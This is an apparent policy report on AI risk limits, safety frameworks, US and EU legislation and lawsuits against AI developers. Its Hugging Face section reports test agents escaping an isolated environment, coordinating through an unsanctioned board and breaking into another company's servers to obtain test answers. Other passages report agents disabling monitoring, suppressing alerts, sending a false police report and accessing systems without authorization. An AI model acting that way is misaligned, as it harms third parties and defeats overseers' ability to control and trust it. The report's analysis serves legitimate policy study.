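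OpenAI has a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. The threshold measures what a model can do rather than how likely a disaster is.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. Most developers could therefore improve a lot without inventing new practices. Copying would help less with risk analysis, where the same company would score only 39%. It would not help developers state an acceptable probability, because there is no example to copy.

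The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. xAI, for example, promised to share its test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. A careful company that writes little down would score badly. SaferAI's staff helped develop the benchmark, and SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, so it is not a neutral judge of every framework. SaferAI has published its reasons for all 780 scores, so anyone can check them.

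Rankings also depend on what an auditor counts. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI scored them almost equally. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies' safety practices more broadly. In it, Anthropic ranked first overall and OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The finding about missing probabilities is more reliable than any of these rankings because it requires only reading the documents.

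### Whether the missing numbers imply overconfidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a more basic criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They argue that a developer should estimate the total risk it creates and stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. They reviewed five frameworks, most from early 2025, and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating that risk. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, but it presents only the three writers' own views.

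The companies instead listed the dangers they could foresee and planned for each one. Collman and colleagues object that this treats any danger missing from the list as negligible. For example, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that Anthropic could justify the omission by showing that the risk of a catastrophe from persuasion was below some stated percentage. Poor understanding of a danger is a reason to give it a wide range of probabilities rather than omit it.

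Suppose a developer has reduced the chance of each of five listed dangers to 1 in 100,000 a year, for a total of 1 in 20,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe that isn't on the list, the true total is about 1 in 950, and further work on the five listed dangers would hardly change it. Early estimates of the chance of a nuclear meltdown were too low mainly because they left out some of the ways one could happen.

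Part of the criticism is out of date. Collman and colleagues complained that developers treated test results as the most a model could do, although users may later find ways to make it do more. OpenAI now says it treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. But SaferAI later found that no company had committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and the probabilities are still missing.

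Collman and colleagues also suspect that the companies avoid honest estimates because these would frighten investors and politicians. They may be right, but the documents can't prove it, and a developer might leave out a number because it has no good way to calculate one.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, takes roughly this position. AI developers lack the kind of component failure records that nuclear engineers use, so their estimates are mostly qualitative, and their numbers often come from asking experts.

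The Frontier Model Forum is right that the estimates are poor, but this doesn't explain the absence of limits, because a developer can decide how much risk to accept before it can measure that risk well. For example, it could announce that it would not accept more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing 1,000 deaths, and admit that it can't yet tell whether its models meet that limit. This would be embarrassing, but outsiders would learn what the company was aiming for and how far its evidence fell short.

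The forum adds that society should set the acceptable level of risk through public debate and democratic decisions. Until a government sets that level, each company does so itself whenever it releases a model.

In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organization sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses any risks. A developer that sets them only after it has a finished model and impatient customers will find it easier to conclude that the risk is acceptable.

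### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to making developers set limits. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define criteria, based on measurable tiers, for accepting each serious risk. They must also allow a margin of safety and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. But they choose the criteria themselves, and may define the tiers by what a model can do.

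A model reaches OpenAI's top tier for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A tester could check whether a model can do this, but nobody could work out from it what yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack OpenAI would tolerate.

American lawmakers have focused on the size of the harm. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American bills on frontier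 AI and finds thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths, along with $1 billion in damage. The European approach also covers harms such as violations of rights and damage to the environment.

These lines are low compared with some others.

| Source | People harmed | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion |
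| Britain's National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

None of these figures is a risk limit, because none comes with a permitted probability. The Californian definition mentions likelihood only in the phrase "foreseeable and material", which a court could apply to a chance of 1 in 100 or perhaps 1 in 100,000. SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. This gives the companies' promises some legal force, but it also gives them a reason to be vague, because a broken promise to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 could be much easier to prove than a broken promise to keep it "acceptable".

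The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but also considers probability. It defines adequate protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Federally licensed independent organizations would assess the largest developers, using methods that they propose and the Commerce Department approves.

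This test could be very permissive. Suppose a model brings $1 billion a year in benefits and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $100 million a year, so the model passes easily, although its risk is 100 times the 1 in 10,000 ceiling in the earlier example. At the same value per life, the test would allow a model with benefits of $100 billion a year to carry an extinction risk of up to about 1 in 800,000 a year, which is 125 times what Stuart Russell considers acceptable. The permitted risk also grows with the product's value, and the people exposed to it may not be the ones who benefit.

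### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic (2026) published a policy proposal in June that included ways for government to block dangerous models. An agency could act if, for instance, a risk assessment or independent evaluation found that a developer's models posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite their safeguards. Anthropic recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's but did not define "significant".

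In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill based on the proposal. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report a catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department. The department would have to take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. The judge could block a model only if the risk involved a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, and reached roughly California's threshold.

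TechSpot remarked sarcastically that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage were apparently not a problem. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* pointed out that the bill would also prevent any other part of the federal government from suspending a model. An Anthropic spokesperson had already told Politico that the bill represented proposals the company had been making to lawmakers since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". That statement does not explain why the threshold should be 50 deaths. The June proposal gives the partial reason that Anthropic wants to cover severe dangers without giving officials overly broad powers. It also says that complying with a federal regime should not by itself protect a developer from liability, so victims of a smaller disaster could still sue.

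The complaint about the 49th death applies to any line, since there will always be a case just below it. A more serious problem is that the line depends on the number of deaths but not on their likelihood. A model with a 10% yearly chance of killing 40 people would cause four expected deaths a year, and the government could not block it on that ground. A model with a one in a million chance of killing 60 people would cross the line, although its expected toll is tens of thousands of times smaller. Whether the government could block the second model would depend on how a judge interpreted the bill's standard of risk. Almost every advanced model would meet the standard if any conceivable route to 50 deaths were enough, but hardly any would if the judge required proof that a disaster was likely.

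### Surveys of experts and the public

The most detailed survey of expert opinion on these questions took place in September and October 2024. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people to rate their agreement with 98 statements. About 70% belonged to a network of AI policy experts run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and the rest were AI researchers outside the network. Of the 166 who took part, 116 finished.

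The respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce, and they worried that companies would underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit. Most thought a company that crossed a threshold should announce it publicly and inform the main people concerned, but respondents did not agree on what else it should do. This is a large gap, because a limit has little effect if nobody knows what happens to a developer that exceeds it.

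Respondents agreed less on how to choose the thresholds and how many levels to have. They were also divided about thresholds based on the computing power used in training, though they widely agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. The survey asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, but Schuett and colleagues do not report general agreement on this, so support for thresholds does not necessarily mean support for a numerical limit on risk.

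The results are weaker evidence about whether to have thresholds at all. The survey had no direct question about this, and the paper acknowledges that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Some respondents still doubted that they are, because the risks are hard to measure. More than half of those invited did not take part, and people who favour thresholds may have been more likely to respond. Respondents were also not asked to name a probability of catastrophe that they would accept.

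A public consultation ran alongside the survey, but open consultations attract people who already have strong views. Opinion polls reach a broader group, but pollsters usually ask how worried people are about AI or whether companies are developing it too fast. Neither answer can be converted into a risk limit. Someone who is very worried, for example, might accept an annual risk of 1 in a million or none at all.

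Russell's claim that humanity would accept a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of extinction is partly about public opinion, so a poll could test it. Because few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million, pollsters would probably do better to ask whether AI should be safer than a nuclear power station, about as safe or less safe, and to repeat the question with different benefits of AI described each time.

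## Lawsuits against AI developers under existing law

No American statute specifies how much risk an AI developer may impose on other people, but victims can already sue under general tort law. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey for the American policy research organization RAND, concludes that developers face considerable exposure to liability, particularly if they skip rigorous safety procedures, but that courts in different states may disagree on important points. Courts have since begun to hear such cases, most of them about chatbots, but have settled few of those points.

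### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: the developer owed the claimant a duty of care, the developer breached that duty by being careless, the breach caused harm, and the harm is of a kind that courts compensate.

By default, a developer must take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. Its duty to prevent purely financial loss or emotional distress is much narrower. Ramakrishnan argues that a careless developer would probably not be liable if its AI sales agent malfunctioned and defrauded a customer, or if its chatbot had sexualized conversations with a child, who suffered severe distress. He wants courts to extend the duty of care to cover AI behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate civil wrong if a person did it.

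This limit could matter a great deal for cyberattacks. Suppose an attack shuts down a hospital's network for a week. If a patient dies because doctors can't see her records, negligence law covers that kind of harm. The hospital has also lost millions of dollars in income, but its buildings and machines are undamaged, so a court might reject most of its claim as purely financial. The developer would then pay for only part of the damage, whereas the economic case for liability assumes that the developer pays for all of it.

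To prove a breach, claimants can compare the developer with its competitors. According to the RAND primer, if most companies take a precaution, courts usually treat omitting it as strong evidence of negligence. Relevant precautions include testing models for dangerous abilities, monitoring how customers use them and protecting the weights from theft. Claimants still have to find out what the company did, which usually means demanding internal documents and paying experts to interpret them. Ramakrishnan expects that victims of truly outrageous behaviour by a model will usually find enough evidence to reach a jury. But the expense reduces what they can get in a settlement and may stop some of them from suing.

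Product liability could make it easier to win a lawsuit against an AI developer, because the claimant could prove that the model was defective instead of proving that the developer was careless. Courts judge a product's design by whether its risks outweigh its usefulness, or by whether it is less safe than consumers would expect. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide would surely be less safe than consumers would expect. But product liability covers goods rather than services, and software has features of both. A company distributes the same app to millions of people, as it would a physical product, but the app gives each person different answers, as a tutor would.

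Causation is especially hard to prove when someone else chose to cause the harm. Most American courts hold a company liable for carelessly enabling another person's wrongdoing if that wrongdoing was reasonably foreseeable. But the RAND primer warns that foreseeability is a "pliable" concept. Some courts require the misuse to have been especially easy to foresee, and others may refuse to impose liability even then. States already disagree in this way about guns. A developer's safeguards against misuse help to prove that it foresaw the misuse, but omitting them would be worse for the developer because their absence would be evidence of carelessness.

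In a federal suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI argues that the attack was not foreseeable because it could not have known what he planned, and that it had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company.

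OpenAI's defence is weaker than a gun maker's would be, because an AI company can have software check conversations for signs of a planned attack, whereas a gun maker has no way of knowing what a buyer intends. The court may still have to decide how reliably such software should work, and what the company should do when the software flags a conversation.

A claimant may also have to work out whom to sue. Eastland (2026) writes in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that a model's behaviour depends on both the company that trained it and whoever is using it, and that few precedents show how to divide the blame. Yao points out that courts have long had rules for dividing liability among several parties, and a California statute already stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The best-known suits so far mostly avoid the problem because the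 company that developed the model also ran the service the victim used. They will therefore offer little guidance for cases in which a hospital or bank deploys another company's model.

### Chatbots and suicide

The first major ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app on which users talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

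Ramakrishnan sees the ruling as some early evidence that victims can get a negligence claim to a jury. He is less comfortable with treating AI models as products. Product liability focuses jurors on the finished product and its consumers, and he thinks this could distract them from the developer's procedures and from harm to everyone else.

In refusing to dismiss the case, the judge decided only that most of Garcia's claims would be legally valid if her allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle the case along with four related ones from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. The RAND primer had predicted that developers would often have a strong financial reason to settle before a verdict. Settlements can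 compensate families much sooner than a trial, but they leave other developers unsure what the law requires.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT guided their son to suicide. The case is still pending. In early 2026 the court coordinated it with about a dozen others so that one judge could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

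The request for coordination described eight of the cases. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four relied on the rule that violating a safety statute can itself count as negligence. Under that rule, a legislature can strengthen a tort claim without creating a new one.

By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is still whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service. The families reply that the company's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are defects. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove the company was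 careless.

The families will also have to prove causation, and the defence can argue that a person who was already suicidal might have died anyway. But they have an unusual kind of evidence: chat logs that record the model's exact messages to someone in the last weeks of their life. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack, by contrast, may never learn that the attacker used AI. This difference may partly explain why chatbot cases reached the courts first. It also makes the number of chatbot cases a poor guide to how often people could sue successfully over other AI harms.

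One of the coordinated cases concerns the death of someone other than the chatbot's user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions, including a belief that she was conspiring against him. His estate is suing OpenAI separately in federal court, where a judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss the suit merely because of the parallel state case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The state case over the mother's death could set the more important precedent for harm to third parties, since the court may have to decide what a developer owes to people its users might attack.

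*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that state governments are suing OpenAI too. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight other attorneys general filed coordinated suits on October 14. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. To win on that claim, a state should not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. But a rule against misleading statements restricts what a company says more than what it builds, so a company could partly comply by promising less about safety. Because similar claims are before courts in nine states, OpenAI may also face conflicting decisions about the same product.

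### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incident to reach the courts so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models in an environment that should have been isolated. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

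OpenAI said that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI said it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face said that no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications were affected (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

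California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that it was a freak event involving "rogue" AI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models could break into networks and sometimes behaved deceptively and destructively to complete a task. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from the models it was testing, then ran them in an environment with exploitable flaws. In the weeks before the attack, according to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organizations' computers.

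If those allegations are true, the argument is strong. Courts generally require that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens, so it would probably not help OpenAI much to argue that nobody expected hundreds of agents to organize an attack together. It is easy to foresee that an agent trained to break into computers might break into the wrong one. The earlier escapes matter most, because after them OpenAI would have known that its own test environment was failing, not just that such environments can fail.

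The state, however, alleges unfair competition and public nuisance rather than negligence. In California, unfair competition includes any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and public nuisance is interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim requires the state to show that Hugging Face suffered a kind of loss that negligence law covers. On unfair competition, the complaint contrasts OpenAI's assurances about strict controls and constant oversight with its record. OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

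California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

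The order to stop the nuisance could matter more than the money. A judge who granted it would have to decide which safeguards make it acceptable to test a model that can hack, and would in effect set a safety standard for OpenAI. Neither California law nor OpenAI's own framework contains a numerical risk limit that the judge could use. The judge could order particular measures, such as cutting test systems off from the internet, but would find it harder to say how small the remaining chance of an escape must be.

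An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions.

Other labs have had similar problems. Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Among other incidents, it alleges that AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Sharing a failing with competitors is not a full defence, and it is a better reason to apply the same rule to all five companies than to excuse one of them.

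### Why hacking law fits autonomous agents badly

If a person had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors could have charged them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. The act requires intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

To convict a human hacker, a prosecutor typically has to show that the defendant intentionally got into a computer without permission. The agents got into Hugging Face's computers, but they can't be prosecuted because they are not legal persons. OpenAI's engineers can be, but as far as anyone has shown, they meant the agents to stay inside the test environment. The statute includes lesser offences for causing damage recklessly or even without fault, but these also require intentional access. Victims can sue for their losses under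 the same statute, but it expressly bars suits over negligently designed software.

Evidence of what the agents were trying to do wouldn't be enough for a prosecutor, who would still need a person or company with the required state of mind. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, and Hugging Face's investigation indicated that they were trying to obtain the answers to the test. Either aim would be good evidence of intent if a human student had broken into an examiner's office, but for an AI agent it shows only what the system was pursuing.

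Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something a person would be prosecuted for, yet nobody would be legally responsible. He is right that this could happen, though not in every case. Negligence doesn't require intent, so if an agent disabled a hospital's equipment and patients died, their families could sue a careless developer. The gap in liability is widest when the loss is purely financial. If an agent breaks into a company's systems, the company may mainly have to pay investigators, rebuild the systems and reassure its customers. It might have no claim under the hacking statute, because no person intended the break-in, and only a weak claim in negligence, because nobody was hurt and nothing was physically damaged.

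The gap may narrow as incidents accumulate. Courts sometimes treat people as intending a result if they knew it was practically certain to follow from their actions. A company that has lost control of its agents 80 times and repeats the same test in the same environment can't easily claim that another escape surprised it. But expecting that some agent may escape is very different from being practically certain that it will attack someone else's computers.

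These cases partly support Dickinson's confidence in general legal principles. The families suing over chatbots are using ordinary negligence and product liability law, and judges have been willing to hear their claims. Existing law fits autonomous agents less well, although he could fairly reply that Congress wrote the hacking statute for a particular technology. The weaknesses in existing liability law matter more because the Trump administration prefers it to new safety rules.

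### What the companies changed

Companies have changed their products and procedures after these events, but it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the lawsuits.

Less than a month after the Raines sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response and thought the company was working urgently to change ChatGPT, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of that month. Character.AI announced in October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

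The theory of liability predicts both changes. But Bonta had also met OpenAI's leaders, the deaths had attracted heavy press coverage, and California's legislature was working on a bill about companion chatbots. A company that wants parents to trust it might have made the same changes without any lawsuit. The new measures also may not have been enough. Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old whose Lebanese family recently joined the San Francisco cases, died in April 2026. His family alleges that when he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone.

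The order of events is clearer for Hugging Face. In a report on August 26, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. Bonta announced his investigation in September and sued in November, so neither step can have prompted those measures. OpenAI may have been anticipating lawsuits, which is how liability is supposed to work. But like a nuclear operator, it also stood to lose from its own accident whether or not anyone sued. According to the complaint, swarms of its agents had also attacked OpenAI's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

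Fear of liability should also have influenced developers before July. They already owed a duty of care, and the RAND primer had warned them two years earlier that it covered storing and testing models as well as releasing them. If California's account is accurate, the risk of liability did not stop OpenAI from testing dangerous models in an insecure environment. Perhaps OpenAI thought a victim was unlikely to win damages for a financial loss, or perhaps competition mattered more. The incident is evidence that deterrence was too weak in this case, but it can't show that liability had no effect, because nobody knows how many more escapes there would have been without it.

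The dispute over disclosure gives some support to Ramakrishnan's worry that liability makes developers less willing to look for dangers and reveal them. California accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A company that expects more lawsuits has a reason to say as little as it can. OpenAI maintains that it has been transparent, and it did voluntarily publish some damaging findings, including that AI agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Bonta cites that finding in his lawsuit, which gives lawyers at other AI companies a reason to advise against publishing similar ones.

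## Statutes and bills that would change AI liability

Legislatures have done little to change who pays when AI causes harm. California has abolished one defence, and a European Union directive is about to make software developers liable for defective products. In the US Congress, some members want developers to pay more often, while others want to protect them or override state laws on AI. The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026.

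| Measure | Who would pay, and when | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, for carelessness or a dangerous defect | In a Senate committee |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers without reasonable safeguards, and reckless operators | Announced October 2026, not passed |
| CLAIM Act | Developers, even if they took reasonable care | Discussion draft |
| RISE Act | Professionals who use AI, instead of its developer | Introduced June 2025, not passed |
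| Great American AI Act | No change to ordinary tort claims | Discussion draft, partly introduced as the FRONTIER Act |
| California's AB 316 | No new liability, but one defence fewer | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, for defects, regardless of care | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

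### The administration's reliance on existing law

The Trump administration argues that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety was to ensure that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, agrees. According to Eastland, President Trump has gone further and said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

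One advantage of this policy is that a general duty of care automatically applies to new kinds of AI. But Bessent's principle is stricter than the law he relies on. Under ordinary negligence, creators are liable only if they were careless, and even careless creators are often not liable if the victim lost only money. Taken literally, his statement implies that Congress should change the law.

The administration has also asked companies for promises. At the White House on September 29, AI executives signed a commitment to certain safety values, including layers of controls and audits. Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Ten days later his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It was responding to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The task force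 said it would not tolerate delay but did not specify a penalty.

The legal basis for a general duty to report is unclear. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that current law does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or hostile groups exploit them. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, might be able to penalize a company for breaking a public promise. That would give the September commitment some legal force, but only if the commission chose to act.

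The main objection is that existing law may not cover autonomous agents, because the federal hacking statute requires intent. The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish raised this problem in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), soon after the Hugging Face break-in. They noted that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland it was unsettled whether AI companies have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility.

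### The Senate hearing on rogue agents

A Senate subcommittee debated liability for AI agents on September 30. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued that an AI agent is a product like any other. He said that if a company makes one recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, the company should be responsible. This position put him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

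Ohm defended existing law but urged Congress to add to it by making AI developers strictly liable. He called the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations and said that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers could both support civil cases. He also saw a place for criminal law, but said lawmakers had written its intent requirements for human offenders. Strict liability is consistent with his defense of the common law because it would make the kinds of case that the common law already allows easier to win.

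Some testimony concerned harms that liability would handle less well. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, described an AI model that guided an attacker into a water utility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 attacks on its login credentials. Because the attacker intended the harm, the hacking statute already covers him, though he would have to be caught. It is harder to decide how much the model's developer should owe.

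Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, recommended mandatory evaluations of models during development and internal use. He also wanted companies to keep records of their agents' reasoning. These records could be as useful to courts as to safety inspectors, because a claimant could use them to show what an agent did and what warning signs its developer could have seen.

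### Two ways to make developers pay for their agents

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the day after the hearing. It would amend the hacking statute to impose civil and criminal liability. Operators would be liable for deploying an agent recklessly. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to a Taiwanese press report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

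The bill would help victims with purely financial losses, who may have no claim under existing law. If an agent broke into a hospital's network and the hospital lost $5 million in income, the hospital would have to show that the developer's safeguards were unreasonable, but not that anyone meant the agent to break in.

The words "should have known" also stop developers from escaping liability by not testing their models. A company that has tested its model and announced that the model can attack well-protected systems could hardly deny knowing about the danger. A rival that avoided such tests could still be liable, because a court could find that a careful company would have run them.

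Criminal liability is the more contentious part. Murphy said executives could face prison, which would give them a personal reason for caution even if their company could not pay for the damage. But American criminal law usually requires more than carelessness for a serious offence, and an engineer could make an honest mistake about which safeguards were reasonable. Fear of prosecution might also make employees less willing to write down their doubts.

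Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took a different approach a week later in her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Her draft would hold developers responsible for harm done by their agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

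In essence, the Hawley-Murphy bill would impose liability for negligence, and Trahan's would impose strict liability. A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would have to pay for the remaining harm under Trahan's bill but not under the Hawley-Murphy bill. Trahan's bill is therefore closer to Bessent's principle than existing law is, although it is the kind of new legislation that the administration says is unnecessary.

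### The AI LEAD Act

The broadest of the federal liability bills is an older one, the *AI LEAD Act*. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it in the Senate in September 2025, after several families had blamed chatbots for their children's suicides. Hawley compared an AI model to a toy car, saying that parents can sue the maker if a defective car injures their child. The bill has been with the Judiciary Committee since its introduction, and ModernAction's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists no scheduled vote.

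The bill would settle by statute that AI systems are products. A claimant could win by proving any one of the following:

- The developer was careless in designing the system.
- It was careless in its instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it.

In the last case, the developer would be strictly liable even if it had exercised "all possible care". The bill's definition of design includes unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer couldn't avoid a design claim just because it hadn't planned a model's behaviour.

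In a design claim, the victim would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative design. For example, the parents of a teenager who died might argue that the company could have made its chatbot end conversations about suicide. They would not need to identify an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake Andersson notes in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* that the bill does not define this phrase. A jury could also infer a defect from the way an accident happened, without proof of exactly what went wrong inside the model. Developers would not have to warn about obvious dangers, but the bill presumes that no danger is obvious to a user under 18.

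Under the bill, a system that breaks an applicable safety regulation automatically counts as defective with respect to the risk that the regulation addresses, while compliance is only evidence in the developer's favour. If a regulator set a binding risk limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, a victim could prove a defect by showing that the model had exceeded it, but a developer that met the limit could still lose. This preserves the incentive to do better than the limit, but does not give developers the certainty that a safe harbour would.

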